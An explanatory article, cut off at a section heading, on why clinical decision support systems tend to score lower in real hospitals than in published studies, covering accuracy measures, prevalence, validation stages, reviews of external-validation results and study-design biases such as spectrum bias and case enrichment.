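# Why clinical decision support systems are often less accurate in practice than in published studies

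## What is a clinical decision support system, and what does its reported accuracy mean?

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that turns an individual patient's data into advice, a risk score or an alert for a clinician. The first ones date from the 1970s and were separate from a hospital's other computer systems. Today they commonly run inside the electronic health record, the software staff use to write notes, prescribe drugs and order tests. Developers usually publish an accuracy figure for their system, and it is often high. Accuracy is often lower when another hospital tries the same system or when clinicians start using it on ordinary patients. The systems and the hospitals account for part of this difference, but the published figure may also measure something narrower than readers suppose.

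### Kinds of system

*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic design, in which software matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised store of medical knowledge, written as IF-THEN rules, and presents the result to a clinician, who decides. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin to a patient whose potassium is low. According to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*, rule-based alerts still made up most decision support in early 2025, and they often come at a bad moment or take too little account of the patient's circumstances. Such rules seldom miscalculate, but an alert can be correct about a patient's low potassium and still be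 of no use for that patient.

Other programs take the symptoms and findings a clinician enters and list possible diagnoses, usually in order of likelihood. Their accuracy depends heavily on how far down the list the correct diagnosis can be and still count. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Diagnosis in Primary Care* (Harada, Miyagami and colleagues, 2021) describes a retrospective study of 93 confirmed diagnoses at a clinic for rare inflammatory diseases. The program had the correct diagnosis among its top five before the physicians reached it in 53.8% of cases, and at the top of the list in 37.6%.

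Image readers analyze X-rays, scans, retinal photographs or tissue slides. Most current ones learn from large sets of example images instead of following written rules. They either mark a suspicious spot or score the whole image. A Google team, for instance, used about 130,000 retinal images to train a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the eye.

Hospitals also use risk scores that software recalculates during a patient's stay, as new vital signs and laboratory results come in. Many of these predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed one of them, the Epic Sepsis Model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates its second version. A single stay produces many predictions, so anyone who evaluates such a score has to choose whether to calculate accuracy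 per stay or per prediction.

The newest kind is the large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in prose. A clinician can describe a case in ordinary words and ask follow-up questions, which rule-based alerts don't allow. But a prose answer has no built-in cut-off between yes and no, so the evaluator must decide what to accept as correct.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these kinds differently. Under its 2026 guidance, drug-interaction warnings and screening reminders are not medical devices if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Sepsis alarms and software that analyses medical images are still devices. The rules also depend on urgency. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking and similar facts, but it does intend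 to enforce them if the same program predicts whether an event will occur within 24 hours.

### The measures, and what each leaves out

Most accuracy figures start from a count of four outcomes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real case: ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients who entered the study between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, of whom 434 had cancer. To count successes and failures, an evaluator needs a reference standard, meaning the test, expert judgement or record that the study treats as the correct diagnosis, and a threshold above which a probability becomes a flag.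 With the threshold at 10%, the counts were these:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by ADNEX | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both measures group people by whether they have the condition, which nobody knows when the flag appears. A clinician looking at a flagged patient therefore needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is 414 of 578, or 72%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who don't have the condition, which is 296 of 316, or 94%.

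Each of these measures is easy to inflate at the expense of another. A program that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. Missed cases don't affect PPV, and NPV is high whenever the disease is rare, even if the program flags nobody. All four also depend on the threshold, which is a medical choice. Setting it at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman who has cancer. When researchers in Van Calster and colleagues' field asked clinicians from several countries what threshold they would choose, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. Two studies of the same model can therefore report quite different sensitivities simply because they used different thresholds.

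The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX's AUROC was 0.91. The 894 women form 199,640 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, and the woman with cancer had the higher score in about 91% of those pairs.

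AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave AUROC at 0.91, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Some researchers call AUROC misleading for rare conditions, because a model can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUROC was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors, but they accept that no AUROC value is high enough to prove a model useful. A reader who sees 0.91 may wrongly take it to mean that 91% of the model's flags are correct.

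Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model gives a hundred patients a risk of 20%, about twenty of them should turn out to have the disease. ADNEX was less well calibrated here than one might expect from its AUROC, as 23% more cancers occurred among the 894 women than it predicted. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every one of these women a risk of 49%, the share who had cancer, would be perfectly calibrated for the group but unable to tell which women were at higher risk.

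None of these measures takes into account the relative harm of a missed cancer and a needless operation. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit for this purpose, which is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the multiplier is one ninth, and ADNEX scores 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery without using a model scores 0.43 on the same counts. So a model with an excellent AUROC may improve decisions only slightly, at least where half the patients have cancer and surgeons use a threshold this low to avoid missing it.

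### The same system with different patients

PPV depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease. The relation is exact:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients who are true positives. The denominator adds the share who are false positives, which is larger when the disease is rarer because more patients don't have it.

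A system with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 might be used on two groups of 10,000 patients each. In the first group, 44% have the disease, which is close to the 47% average that *Reproducibility of artificial intelligence models in computed tomography of the head* gives for test sets in its field, compared with 22% in real-world data. In the second group, 3.3% have the disease, which is the share of hospital stays with sepsis in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

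| Per 10,000 patients | Prevalence 44% | Prevalence 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 4,400 | 330 |
| Correctly flagged | 3,960 | 297 |
| Missed | 440 | 33 |
| Wrongly flagged | 560 | 967 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 5,040 | 8,703 |
| PPV | 88% | 23% |
| NPV | 92% | 99.6% |

In both columns, the same system catches nine in ten cases and correctly leaves nine in ten non-cases unflagged. The only difference is the mix of patients, which is why its flags are nearly always right in the first group but wrong three times out of four in the second. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, doesn't reflect this change because it is 90% in both groups. A program that never flagged anyone would have a higher overall accuracy in the second group, at 96.7%.

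Real systems show the same pattern. In one study of 409 US hospitals, the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.8% to 12%. *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data* reports simulations in which a single algorithm, predicting sepsis 12 hours ahead, had a PPV of 8.3% at the low end of that range and about 40% at the high end. For rare diseases, the PPV can be even lower. Harada and colleagues cite a model for the early diagnosis of lupus, an autoimmune disease, that had a sensitivity of 34% and a specificity of 90%. If 1% of the patients tested had lupus, its PPV would be about 3%.

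The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but in real hospitals they may change. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, lists other factors that can alter how a model behaves, including the range of cases, how staff acquire images, the reference standard and the routes by which patients arrive. The formula gives the part of the fall in PPV that would happen even if sensitivity and specificity did not change.

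### Stages of testing

In internal validation, which comes first, developers test the finished model on data from the same source as the training data, either by holding some back or by splitting the data repeatedly. External validation uses patients from another hospital, region or source, and Van Calster and colleagues also count patients from a different period. It helps to check which of these a paper means by "validation". *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) documents the confusion in studies of deep learning for medical images, and some machine-learning researchers use the word for choosing between candidate models, which does not test the final one.

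Both kinds of validation can run entirely on old records. In silent running, a hospital connects the system to live data but hides the output from staff. The system has to handle results that arrive late or not at all, but nobody's care changes. In live use, staff see the output, so an evaluation covers their behaviour as well as the software. Scoring is also harder, because if a nurse acts on an early warning and the patient never develops sepsis, the record may show a false alarm even if the nurse's action prevented it.

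A randomised trial randomly assigns patients, clinicians or whole wards to groups with or without the system. Because random assignment makes the groups comparable, a later difference between them is more likely to be due to the system. Much of the published evidence is far weaker than this. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that 24% involved prospective deployment, while 64% reported only technical measures, with no data on clinical workflow.

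### Right output, better decision, healthier patient

Technical measures show whether a system's output is correct, but not whether it helps clinicians make better decisions. A correct flag changes nothing if the doctor already knew about the problem or ignores the flag. Even a better decision may not improve the patient's health, for instance when no good treatment exists.

Evidence on one of these does not carry over to the next. Sutton and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 87 family medicine residents worked through 30 test cases. Residents with DXplain, a program that lists probable diagnoses, scored 84%, and those without it scored 74%. This is good evidence about decisions on prepared cases, but no patient's health was at stake. A study by Semler and colleagues, included in Kruse and Ehrbar's review *Effects of Computerized Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance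 and Patient Outcomes* (2020), did measure deaths. Mortality was 14% in one group and 15% in the other, which was not a significant difference, and staff made little use of the tool.

Kruse and Ehrbar's 2020 tally is more favorable. They found better clinician performance in 25 of 38 instances and better patient outcomes in 22 of 36, with no harm in any. Reviews from 1998, 2005 and 2011 had also found better clinician performance in more than half of their studies, but too little evidence to determine whether patient outcomes improved. The 2020 tally doesn't settle that question either, because Kruse and Ehrbar count better screening and better feedback as medical outcomes. Under "improved symptoms" they also include a study in which patients were more likely to have controlled blood pressure (86% against 82%) if their clinic lacked at least one decision support function.

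### Reviews, pooled results and prediction intervals

Kruse and Ehrbar's paper is a systematic review, in which reviewers fix a question, search databases by a stated method, apply set rules for which studies to include, and assess the quality of the included studies. Waldock and colleagues started with 3,296 records and ended with 50 studies. Unlike Kruse and Ehrbar, they also did a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' numerical results into a weighted average.

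An average is meaningful only if the numbers being averaged measure the same thing, which can't be assumed in this field. For one model that predicts bleeding, the table in Waldock and colleagues' review lists an AUROC of 0.824 and, in a separate column headed "AUC", a value of 0.141. Many papers use the two names interchangeably, but these values cannot be the same measure, so the review's pooled AUC doesn't show how well the systems rank patients.

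Even a sound average may be a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. Reviewers report a statistic called I², the share of the variation between results that chance alone does not explain. Waldock and colleagues found an I² of at least 98.9% for every measure they pooled. With variation like that, a prediction interval is more useful to a buyer than the usual confidence interval, because it gives the range in which performance in a new, similar setting would be expected to fall. It stays wide if hospitals really differ, while the confidence interval shrinks as studies accumulate because it measures only the uncertainty about the average.

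Suppose a meta-analysis finds an average AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.01, and that true performance varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.78 to 0.82. The 95% prediction interval combines both sources of uncertainty, √(0.05² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.051, and extends about twice that far on either side of the average, from 0.70 to 0.90. It would be wider if the meta-analysis included only a few studies. A hospital at the bottom of that range would have a mediocre system, and its staff could not have foreseen this from the confidence interval alone.

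## How far does accuracy fall outside the original study, and how sure are the reviews?

Researchers can measure a fall in accuracy only if they validate the same system both internally and externally and report the same measure each time. Most systems are never externally validated. *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) found 355 studies of programs that predict deterioration in intensive care, of which only 39 (11%) included a test at a hospital that had not contributed to the program's development. Estimates of the fall therefore come from the minority of systems that researchers chose to test elsewhere, and they vary with what each group of reviewers counted.

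### Tests on records from other hospitals

Two of the reviews that collect such pairs of results concern radiology. For *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) searched PubMed for peer-reviewed papers from January 2015 to 1 April 2021. They included only papers that reported an external test of a deep-learning program, which learns patterns directly from example images, and excluded programs that also used information other than images.

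The RAISE review (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022, in *Radiology artificial intelligence*) had broader inclusion criteria but covered a shorter period, 2015 to 2019. It included papers on any deep-learning task in clinical radiology, including outlining an organ or tumour, whether or not they had an external test. Of its 535 papers, 109 reported a test at another institution, and 77 of those gave figures the reviewers could compare directly.

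Rockenschaub and colleagues searched up to 29 April 2022 for machine-learning models that use routinely recorded data to warn of deterioration within seven days. They counted a test as external only if the hospital was in a different place and had not supplied any development data, so a test on later patients from the same hospital did not count.

| Review | Comparisons | Change on external data |
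|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 86 algorithms | 81% did worse, 49% by at least 0.05 and 24% by at least 0.10 |
| Kelly and colleagues | 77 studies | Average fall of 6%, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss; 78% fell by 10% or less |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | 38 studies | Average AUROC fall of 0.037, ranging from a gain of 0.14 to a loss of 0.32; 39% fell by more than 0.05 |

When a model's AUROC falls by 0.05, from 0.90 to 0.85, the share of patient pairs it ranks in the wrong order rises from 10% to 15%, a 50% increase in errors. A loss of 0.32, the largest in intensive care, would take a model from 0.85 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

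The evidence that accuracy usually falls on new data is fairly strong. If new data made no difference, about as many algorithms would improve as decline by chance, but 70 of Yu and colleagues' 86 declined. Kelly and colleagues' result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two groups searched the same field over overlapping years and probably counted many of the same papers. The intensive care result is stronger confirmation because it comes from a different kind of system using a different kind of data.

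The average size of the fall is harder to interpret because Kelly and colleagues' 6% covers papers that measured different things. In their collection as a whole, 35% of papers relied mainly on the Dice score, which measures how far the program's outline overlaps an expert's. Another 29% used the area under the curve, which measures how well the program ranks patients, and 15% used accuracy. A 6% worse outline and a 6% worse ranking have different consequences.

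Rockenschaub and colleagues compared only AUROCs, which avoids this problem but ignores calibration. Their average may also overstate how much AUROC falls because of the move to a new hospital. When a paper had tried several algorithms, they recorded the one that did best in internal validation. The best result is usually partly due to luck, so part of the fall would have happened on any new dataset, even one from the same hospital.

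Of the 39 intensive care studies with an external test, 31 used one or both of two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, and 12 used no other data. The average therefore largely describes what happens when a model moves between a few well-known US databases. It may be a poor guide to a hospital in another country or one with less tidy records.

Some models improved, with AUROC rising by more than 0.05 in 9% of the intensive care comparisons. Rockenschaub and colleagues attribute this to differences between the patients. Sick patients are easier for any model to identify at a hospital where they are much sicker than the rest. AUROC can fall where that difference is smaller, so a lower AUROC at a new hospital doesn't by itself prove that the model learned something wrong.

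Buyers would benefit from knowing in advance which systems will lose the most accuracy. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristics associated with a larger drop, though with 86 algorithms they could have missed a moderate association. Rockenschaub and colleagues likewise found no sign that models predicting death, which hospitals record reliably, kept their accuracy better than models predicting complications such as sepsis or kidney injury, which have to be inferred from the record.

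A program that falls short of its published accuracy is not necessarily worse than current practice. *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation*, a review of breast cancer screening with a search up to 10 December 2020, covers 13 studies and 148,361 patients. Ten of the studies evaluated commercial products. The reviewers compared the programs with radiologists, not with the programs' own earlier results. Five studies compared the program alone with radiologists, and in three of them the program was more accurate, by 0.02 to 0.13 in area under the curve.

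A program may thus lose some accuracy outside the original study and still match the people who now do the work. But the evidence for this is weak. All 13 studies were retrospective. There were concerns about how researchers had selected patients in nine studies, and about the reference standard in nine. Only two studies obtained cancer outcomes from a regional registry, which can include cancers diagnosed later at a different clinic.

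### Live use

Nearly all these comparisons are between one set of records and another. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Perform in Clinical Settings?*, examined what happened once clinicians were using the systems. They searched four databases for original studies of machine-learning decision support in clinical settings, published from January 2016 to April 2021, and found 32, including nine randomised trials. Only 12 reported how accurate the system was in use.

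Their conclusion was that performance "degraded in clinical settings compared to model validation". Seven of the 12 studies have no earlier validation figure in their table, so nobody can calculate a change from it. The conclusion rests on the other five:

| System | Before clinical use | In clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood cataract, diagnosis | Accuracy 98.9% | Accuracy 87.4% |
| Childhood cataract, treatment advice | Accuracy 97.6% | Accuracy 70.8% |
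| Delirium in hospital patients | AUROC 0.91 | AUROC 0.86 |
| Monitoring of the endoscope during colonoscopy | AUROC 0.84 to 0.95 for one task, 0.90 for another | Accuracy 97.9% and 94.3% |
| Identification of small polyps during colonoscopy | Sensitivity 93% and 95% | Measures named, but no values |
| Neuromuscular disease | AUROC 0.92 to 1; accuracy 89.5% | PPV 83% to 100%; NPV 97% to 100% |

Only the cataract and delirium systems have the same measure reported for both the original study and later use, and both performed worse later. The cataract system's performance fell more for treatment advice than for diagnosis, and the specificity of its treatment advice in the clinic was 44%. The endoscope monitor's earlier figures can't be directly compared with its higher figures in use, because accuracy and AUROC are different measures. The neuromuscular system's figures can't be directly compared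 either, because the later ones are predictive values, which vary with prevalence.

So the general statement that performance degraded is true of two of the five systems, and may or may not be true of the other three. A more solid finding is that 20 of these 32 studies of systems in clinical settings gave no figure for accuracy there.

### Models that held up and models that collapsed

Two reviews from 2026 include more recent work, and both contain results that seem to contradict the picture of a general decline.

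Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, reviewed papers from January 2020 to March 2026 on programs that use voice recordings, handwriting, gait, brain scans and other data to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from other people. Studies needed at least 20 participants and could not rely solely on self-reported diagnoses. The search left 2,046 possible papers, too many to read in full, so the reviewers took up to 50 of the most cited for most types of data and ended with 264 studies. The median accuracy of the best model in each study was 95.3%.

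Only 20 of the 264 studies tested a model on an independent group of people or dataset, and ten of those gave results for both the original and the independent data that the reviewers could compare. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. One model that uses electrical recordings from the brain went from 99.7% to 99.9%. Another, which combines several types of data, scored 97.5% on its original data and about 96% on each of two outside datasets. Other models declined much more. A brain-imaging model lost 29 percentage points on scans from a different dataset, and a voice model's AUROC dropped from 0.98 to 0.78 on a different collection of recordings. A model based on body fluids started lower, at 0.83, and still fell to 0.72.

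The successes call for some caution because two of the external test sets on which models did well contained only 42 and 73 scans. A model that gets 40 of 42 scans right scores 95%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. Pinto Neto and Pinho declined to calculate an average fall because they considered ten comparisons too few and the teams that publish both figures atypical. They consider the direction of the change more informative than its size, which seems right.

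In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 29 studies, nine of which had an external test. They searched five databases for papers from January 2014 to April 2026 and included studies that used a recognised reference standard and reported enough data to work out the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. Pooled sensitivity was 0.90 in the nine studies with an external test and 0.92 in the 20 with internal validation only. Pooled specificity was 0.92 and 0.94, respectively.

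Lupus models tested on new patients were almost as accurate as those tested internally, but the two groups of studies contain different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether any one model became less accurate. Wang and colleagues describe the difference between the groups as significant, yet the confidence interval for sensitivity in the internal group (0.89 to 0.94) lies entirely inside the interval for the external group (0.77 to 0.96). These data can't establish a fall in accuracy or rule out a large one.

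The prediction interval is more useful here. For sensitivity in the external group, it runs from 0.32 to 0.99. If a hospital outside these studies used a similar program on 100 patients with lupus, the program would miss ten of them at the average sensitivity, but anywhere from one to 68 across the interval. The interval for specificity runs from 0.53 to 0.99, which implies anywhere from one to 47 false alarms among 100 people without the disease.

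Most settings would fall nearer the average than the ends of that range. Still, the width of the interval implies that more than a quarter of new settings would have a sensitivity below 0.80. Part of the width may also come from differences between tasks. Five of the nine external studies were about recognising lupus itself, three about its effects on the brain and one about its effects on the kidneys. But restricting the analysis to the 17 studies on recognising lupus, including both internal and external tests, narrows the interval only to between 0.53 and 0.99.

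I², the usual measure of heterogeneity, would not have shown this on its own. For sensitivity in the nine external studies it was 38%, which Wang and colleagues class as low. I² is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between studies, so it is small when chance variation is large, as it is in small studies. The smallest study in this review had 26 participants. If a program's true sensitivity is 90%, a study with 20 lupus patients will report between 80% and 100% about 19 times out of 20. Hospitals therefore have to differ a great deal before their differences can be distinguished from chance.

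The low I² also affected how Wang and colleagues graded the certainty of their evidence. They used GRADE, a standard scheme, and under their rules inconsistency between studies lowered the grade only if I² exceeded 50%. The external results were therefore graded "high", even though the prediction interval ranges from missing two thirds of patients to missing almost none. The grade is defensible for average accuracy, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on it when predicting its own results.

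### A pooled average that mixes two measures

Waldock and colleagues report the lowest average. They searched PubMed and the Cochrane Library up to 6 December 2024 for studies of decision support that learns from data, and included 50 studies from 17 medical specialties. Pooled sensitivity was 0.66, specificity 0.82 and accuracy 0.77. The pooled AUC was 0.652 (confidence interval 0.562 to 0.743). The median AUC in Kelly and colleagues' radiology papers was 0.903, and a reader comparing the two might conclude that these systems become much less accurate under scrutiny.

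Most of that gap disappears once the inputs are examined. Waldock and colleagues define AUC in their methods as AUROC. Their results table nevertheless has a separate column for each, and the bleeding model mentioned earlier is one of 13 models with two very different values:

| Model | AUROC column | AUC column |
|---|---|---|
| Gestational diabetes, with fasting blood tests | 0.860 | 0.551 |
| Gestational diabetes, data from a routine visit | 0.690 | 0.256 |
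| Gestational diabetes, no hospital visit | 0.687 | 0.320 |
| Major bleeding, combined neural networks | 0.824 | 0.141 |
| Major bleeding, older HAS-BLED score | 0.642 | 0.135 |

The original papers explain the second column. *An explainable machine learning-based clinical decision support system* (Du, Rafferty and colleagues, 2022) predicted diabetes in pregnancy and reported two areas for each model, labelled separately. The values 0.551, 0.256 and 0.320 are areas under the precision–recall curve. *A deep-learning approach to predict bleeding risk over time in patients* (Shahryari Fard, Perkins and Wells, 2024) reports an AUROC of 82% and a precision–recall area of 14% for its combined model. The other nine bleeding models have values between 0.063 and 0.188 in the AUC column. These are almost certainly precision–recall areas too, because an AUROC of 0.063 would mean that a model ranked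 nearly every pair of patients in the wrong order.

A precision–recall curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the threshold changes. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but an area under the precision–recall curve roughly equal to the prevalence. In the bleeding study, 118 of 2,542 patients (4.6%) had a major bleed, so guessing would score about 0.05, and the model's 0.14 is about three times that. A reader who mistakes 0.14 for an AUROC will think the model does much worse than guessing.

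Waldock and colleagues appear to have averaged precision–recall areas together with the other AUCs. Their pooled AUC draws on 58 measurements, and the AUC column has 58 entries, including 13 precision–recall areas. The plain average of those entries is 0.652, which matches the pooled figure to three decimal places.

The meta-analysis's pooled average matches the unweighted average because its weights are nearly equal. Each result has a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where v is the result's sampling variance (a measure of its uncertainty) and τ² is the variance between results. The reported τ² of 0.1227 is so much larger than v for almost every study in the table that differences in v barely change the weights.

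The effect of the mixture is easy to calculate:

| Entries in the average | Number | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| The AUC column as printed | 58 | 0.65 |
| Without the 13 precision–recall areas | 45 | 0.79 |
| With those 13 replaced by the same models' AUROCs | 58 | 0.77 |
| The same, plus 24 entries that appear only in the AUROC column | 82 | 0.78 |

The mistake lowers the average by about 0.12, more than three times the drop that Rockenschaub and colleagues measured when they tested intensive care models at a new hospital.

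Correcting this fault doesn't make the average trustworthy, because it has others. The 58 entries come from only 20 studies. One study of 459 patients supplies eight of them, and the bleeding study supplies ten. Six of those ten are adapted versions of older clinical scores rather than artificial intelligence. Shahryari Fard and colleagues included them for comparison.

The older scores also lower the pooled sensitivity. One of them detected 3% of the bleeds. Another detected none and seems to have been left out of the calculation, since the average of the 40 sensitivities above zero in the table is 0.66, the same as the pooled figure. Without the other five older scores, that average would be about 0.70.

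Waldock and colleagues also did not always follow their own inclusion rules. The rules exclude rule-based programs and conversational agents, and the reviewers rejected some papers for being simulations. Yet the 50 included studies contain a 2006 bone-scan program that the review's own table describes as rule-based, a comparison of ChatGPT-4 with Gemini, and a paper with "A Simulation Study" in its title. The results table also includes two studies that are missing from the list of 50.

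The share of prospective work is uncertain for a similar reason. Waldock and colleagues put prospective deployment at 24% in one passage and prospective validation at 8% in another. Different definitions might explain that gap, but they can't explain why Waldock and colleagues write that six studies reported how often clinicians used the system, and later that none did.

Heterogeneity is also high (an I² of at least 98.9%), as expected when the studies cover strep throat, antibiotic resistance, shoulder surgery and death from sepsis. Waldock and colleagues argue that the variation reflects real diversity and shows the need to validate systems within each specialty. That is a fair reading, but such diversity is also a reason not to pool the results. Their average and τ² imply a 95% prediction interval for AUC from about −0.04 to 1.34, which covers every possible value, since an AUC must lie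 between 0 and 1.

Even a correct average of these studies would not measure how far accuracy falls, because only 16 of the 50 included an external validation. The other 34 tested a model only on data from its own source, where a low figure may just mean that the task was hard.

### What the pooled figures can support

The reviews that compare each system's accuracy inside and outside its original study agree reasonably well on a typical loss. About half of the radiology algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed lost 0.05 or more, Kelly and colleagues found an average loss of 6%, and the intensive care models lost 0.037 in AUROC. If a hospital has only an internal result for one of these kinds of system, it can expect a somewhat lower figure on its own patients, and a drop of 0.10 would not be surprising.

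Subtracting 0.05 from the developers' published figure doesn't give a reliable estimate of a system's accuracy elsewhere. The changes range from clear gains to a complete loss of usefulness, so an average over many systems doesn't predict the change for a particular one.

The searches for five of the eight reviews also ended by April 2022, so those reviews describe the systems of that time. The Parkinson's review shows that losses on outside data continued in at least one field up to early 2026, but its ten comparisons are too few to show whether the losses have become smaller. None of the reviews with paired results covers drug-interaction warnings or programs that list possible diagnoses, and the figures for radiology may not apply to them.

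Selective publication probably makes the fall in accuracy look smaller than it is. Kelly and colleagues suspected this because so many papers reported excellent results both in the original setting and elsewhere. A team whose model fails at a second hospital has less reason to write up the result, and a journal may be less interested in publishing it.

There are hints of the same thing in the Parkinson's studies, where smaller samples tended weakly to go with higher accuracy, although among brain-imaging studies larger samples did. Wang and colleagues found no such pattern for lupus, but they point out that their statistical test has little power with so few studies and can't detect researchers who report only their best model. The intensive care average is biased in the opposite direction because it uses each paper's best-performing algorithm. Nobody has worked out the net effect of these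 biases.

The largest gap in the evidence is on live use. In Kelly and colleagues' review, 98% of the papers were retrospective, and in the lupus review all of them were. A model that works on a second archive has still not been tested with missing results, changing equipment or a busy ward. The only evidence in these reviews that uses the same measure before and after live use began comes from the cataract system and the delirium system.

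## How do study methods make a system look more accurate than it is?

A system can seem to lose accuracy at a second hospital partly because its published accuracy was too high. This happens when researchers test the system on unusually easy cases or let it learn some of the answers beforehand. A fairer test at the original hospital would have given a lower figure.

Reviewers use checklists to look for faults in a study's methods. The usual one for diagnostic tests, QUADAS-2, covers four areas: how researchers chose the patients, how they ran the test under study, how they established the correct diagnosis, and whether all patients went through the same steps. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear. Bias means a systematic error, which a larger study doesn't remove. If the patients in a study are unusually easy to diagnose, including ten times as many of them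 makes the accuracy estimate more precise, but it is still too high.

### Leaving out the difficult patients

A program's sensitivity and specificity depend on the circumstances of the study, according to *Has the quality of reporting improved*. Advanced pneumonia is easier to see on an X-ray than early pneumonia, and pneumonia is easier to rule out in a healthy volunteer than in a patient whose lungs look cloudy because of heart failure. Spectrum bias arises when researchers test a program mainly on clear-cut cases and healthy people and leave out the patients in between.

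Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic with a cough, and 200 of them have pneumonia. A program reads their X-rays with these results:

| Group | Patients | Classified correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pneumonia | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Early pneumonia | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Clear lungs | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Another lung disease that looks similar | 200 | 120 | 60% |

For the whole clinic, sensitivity is 162 of 200, or 81%, and specificity is 690 of 800, or 86%. If the researchers drop the 80 early cases and the 200 people with another lung disease, both figures rise to 95%, although neither the program nor its threshold has changed. Overall sensitivity is an average of the sensitivities in the two pneumonia groups, weighted by size (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%). By changing the mix, researchers could truthfully report any sensitivity from 60% to 95%.

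Researchers can make a system look more accurate than it is by excluding blurred images or cases on which the experts disagreed, even if the exclusions sound sensible. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with expert clinicians on medical images. They list failure to analyse every enrolled patient among the major deficiencies.

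Poor selection of patients is common in imaging research. Reviewers who applied QUADAS-2, a tool for assessing bias, to 279 deep-learning studies published by January 2020 found a high or unclear risk of bias from patient selection in 72% of eye studies, 77% of chest studies and 76% of breast studies. The main reasons were sampling problems and case–control designs, in which researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately.

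Readers often can't check the mix of patients in a study. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, a September 2025 review, covers 27 studies of programs that recognise a swollen optic nerve. Most of the studies left out clinical and demographic information about the patients.

### Adding sick patients

Enrichment means giving a test set a higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see. This helps when a disease is rare. A thousand ordinary screening mammograms, for example, may include only four to six cancers, far too few to estimate sensitivity. If the added cases are typical of the disease, sensitivity and specificity stay valid, but positive predictive value (PPV) and overall accuracy do not, because both depend on how common the disease is.

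In the studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, the median share of diseased cases in the test set was 44%. The median was also 44% in 37 studies, published between 2010 and May 2019, that compared clinicians' readings of images with and without a machine-learning program. The two medians match partly because the collections share a few studies, but both are far above the share of patients who have the disease in a screening clinic.

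Raising the share of patients with pneumonia in the example above from 20% to 44%, without dropping anyone, increases the PPV from 60% to 82%. If the researchers also drop the borderline patients, the PPV reaches 94%.

The share of diseased cases can differ widely even between tests of the same product. SecondLook is a commercial program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. One of the 37 studies tested it on 300 cases, half of them with cancer, while another tested an earlier version on 21,855 cases, of which 94 had cancer. PPVs from studies with such different shares of cancer cases can't be compared.

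### An unreliable or circular reference standard

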